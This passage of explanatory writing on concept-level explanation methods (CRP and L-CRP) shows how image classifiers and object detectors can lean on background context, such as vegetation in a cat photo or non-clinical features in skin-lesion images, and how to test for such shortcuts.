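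The regional analysis also showed a weaker dependence on the background in a photo of a cat and a dog. The ordinary heatmap assigned a little relevance to some flowers far from the cat. When Achtibat and colleagues selected this area, the two most relevant channels responded to flowerpots and to pasture. The model had apparently used the vegetation as weak evidence for "tabby cat". The researchers did not report a test with the flowers removed, so it is unclear whether the dependence would ever change a prediction.

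They report that a network that analyses photos of skin lesions depends strongly on features with no clinical meaning. This fault is more serious than the watermark on the safe, because such a feature could be missing from a patient's photo or appear next to a harmless mole. A hospital would need to know how often removing the feature changes the diagnosis, which relevance scores alone do not show.

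*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) introduces L-CRP, which extends CRP to models that outline objects or draw boxes around them. An ordinary heatmap is especially uninformative for these models because it tends to repeat the outline or box the model has already produced. L-CRP splits the evidence for each object into concepts and measures how much each concept depends on the object's surroundings. Its developers report validating these context scores and using them to reveal background bias.

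A detector may reasonably use an object's surroundings, such as a road that helps identify a distant car, but it should also find a car parked on grass. To tell helpful context from a harmful shortcut, a developer can replace the background, leave the object unchanged, and count how many objects the model then misses.
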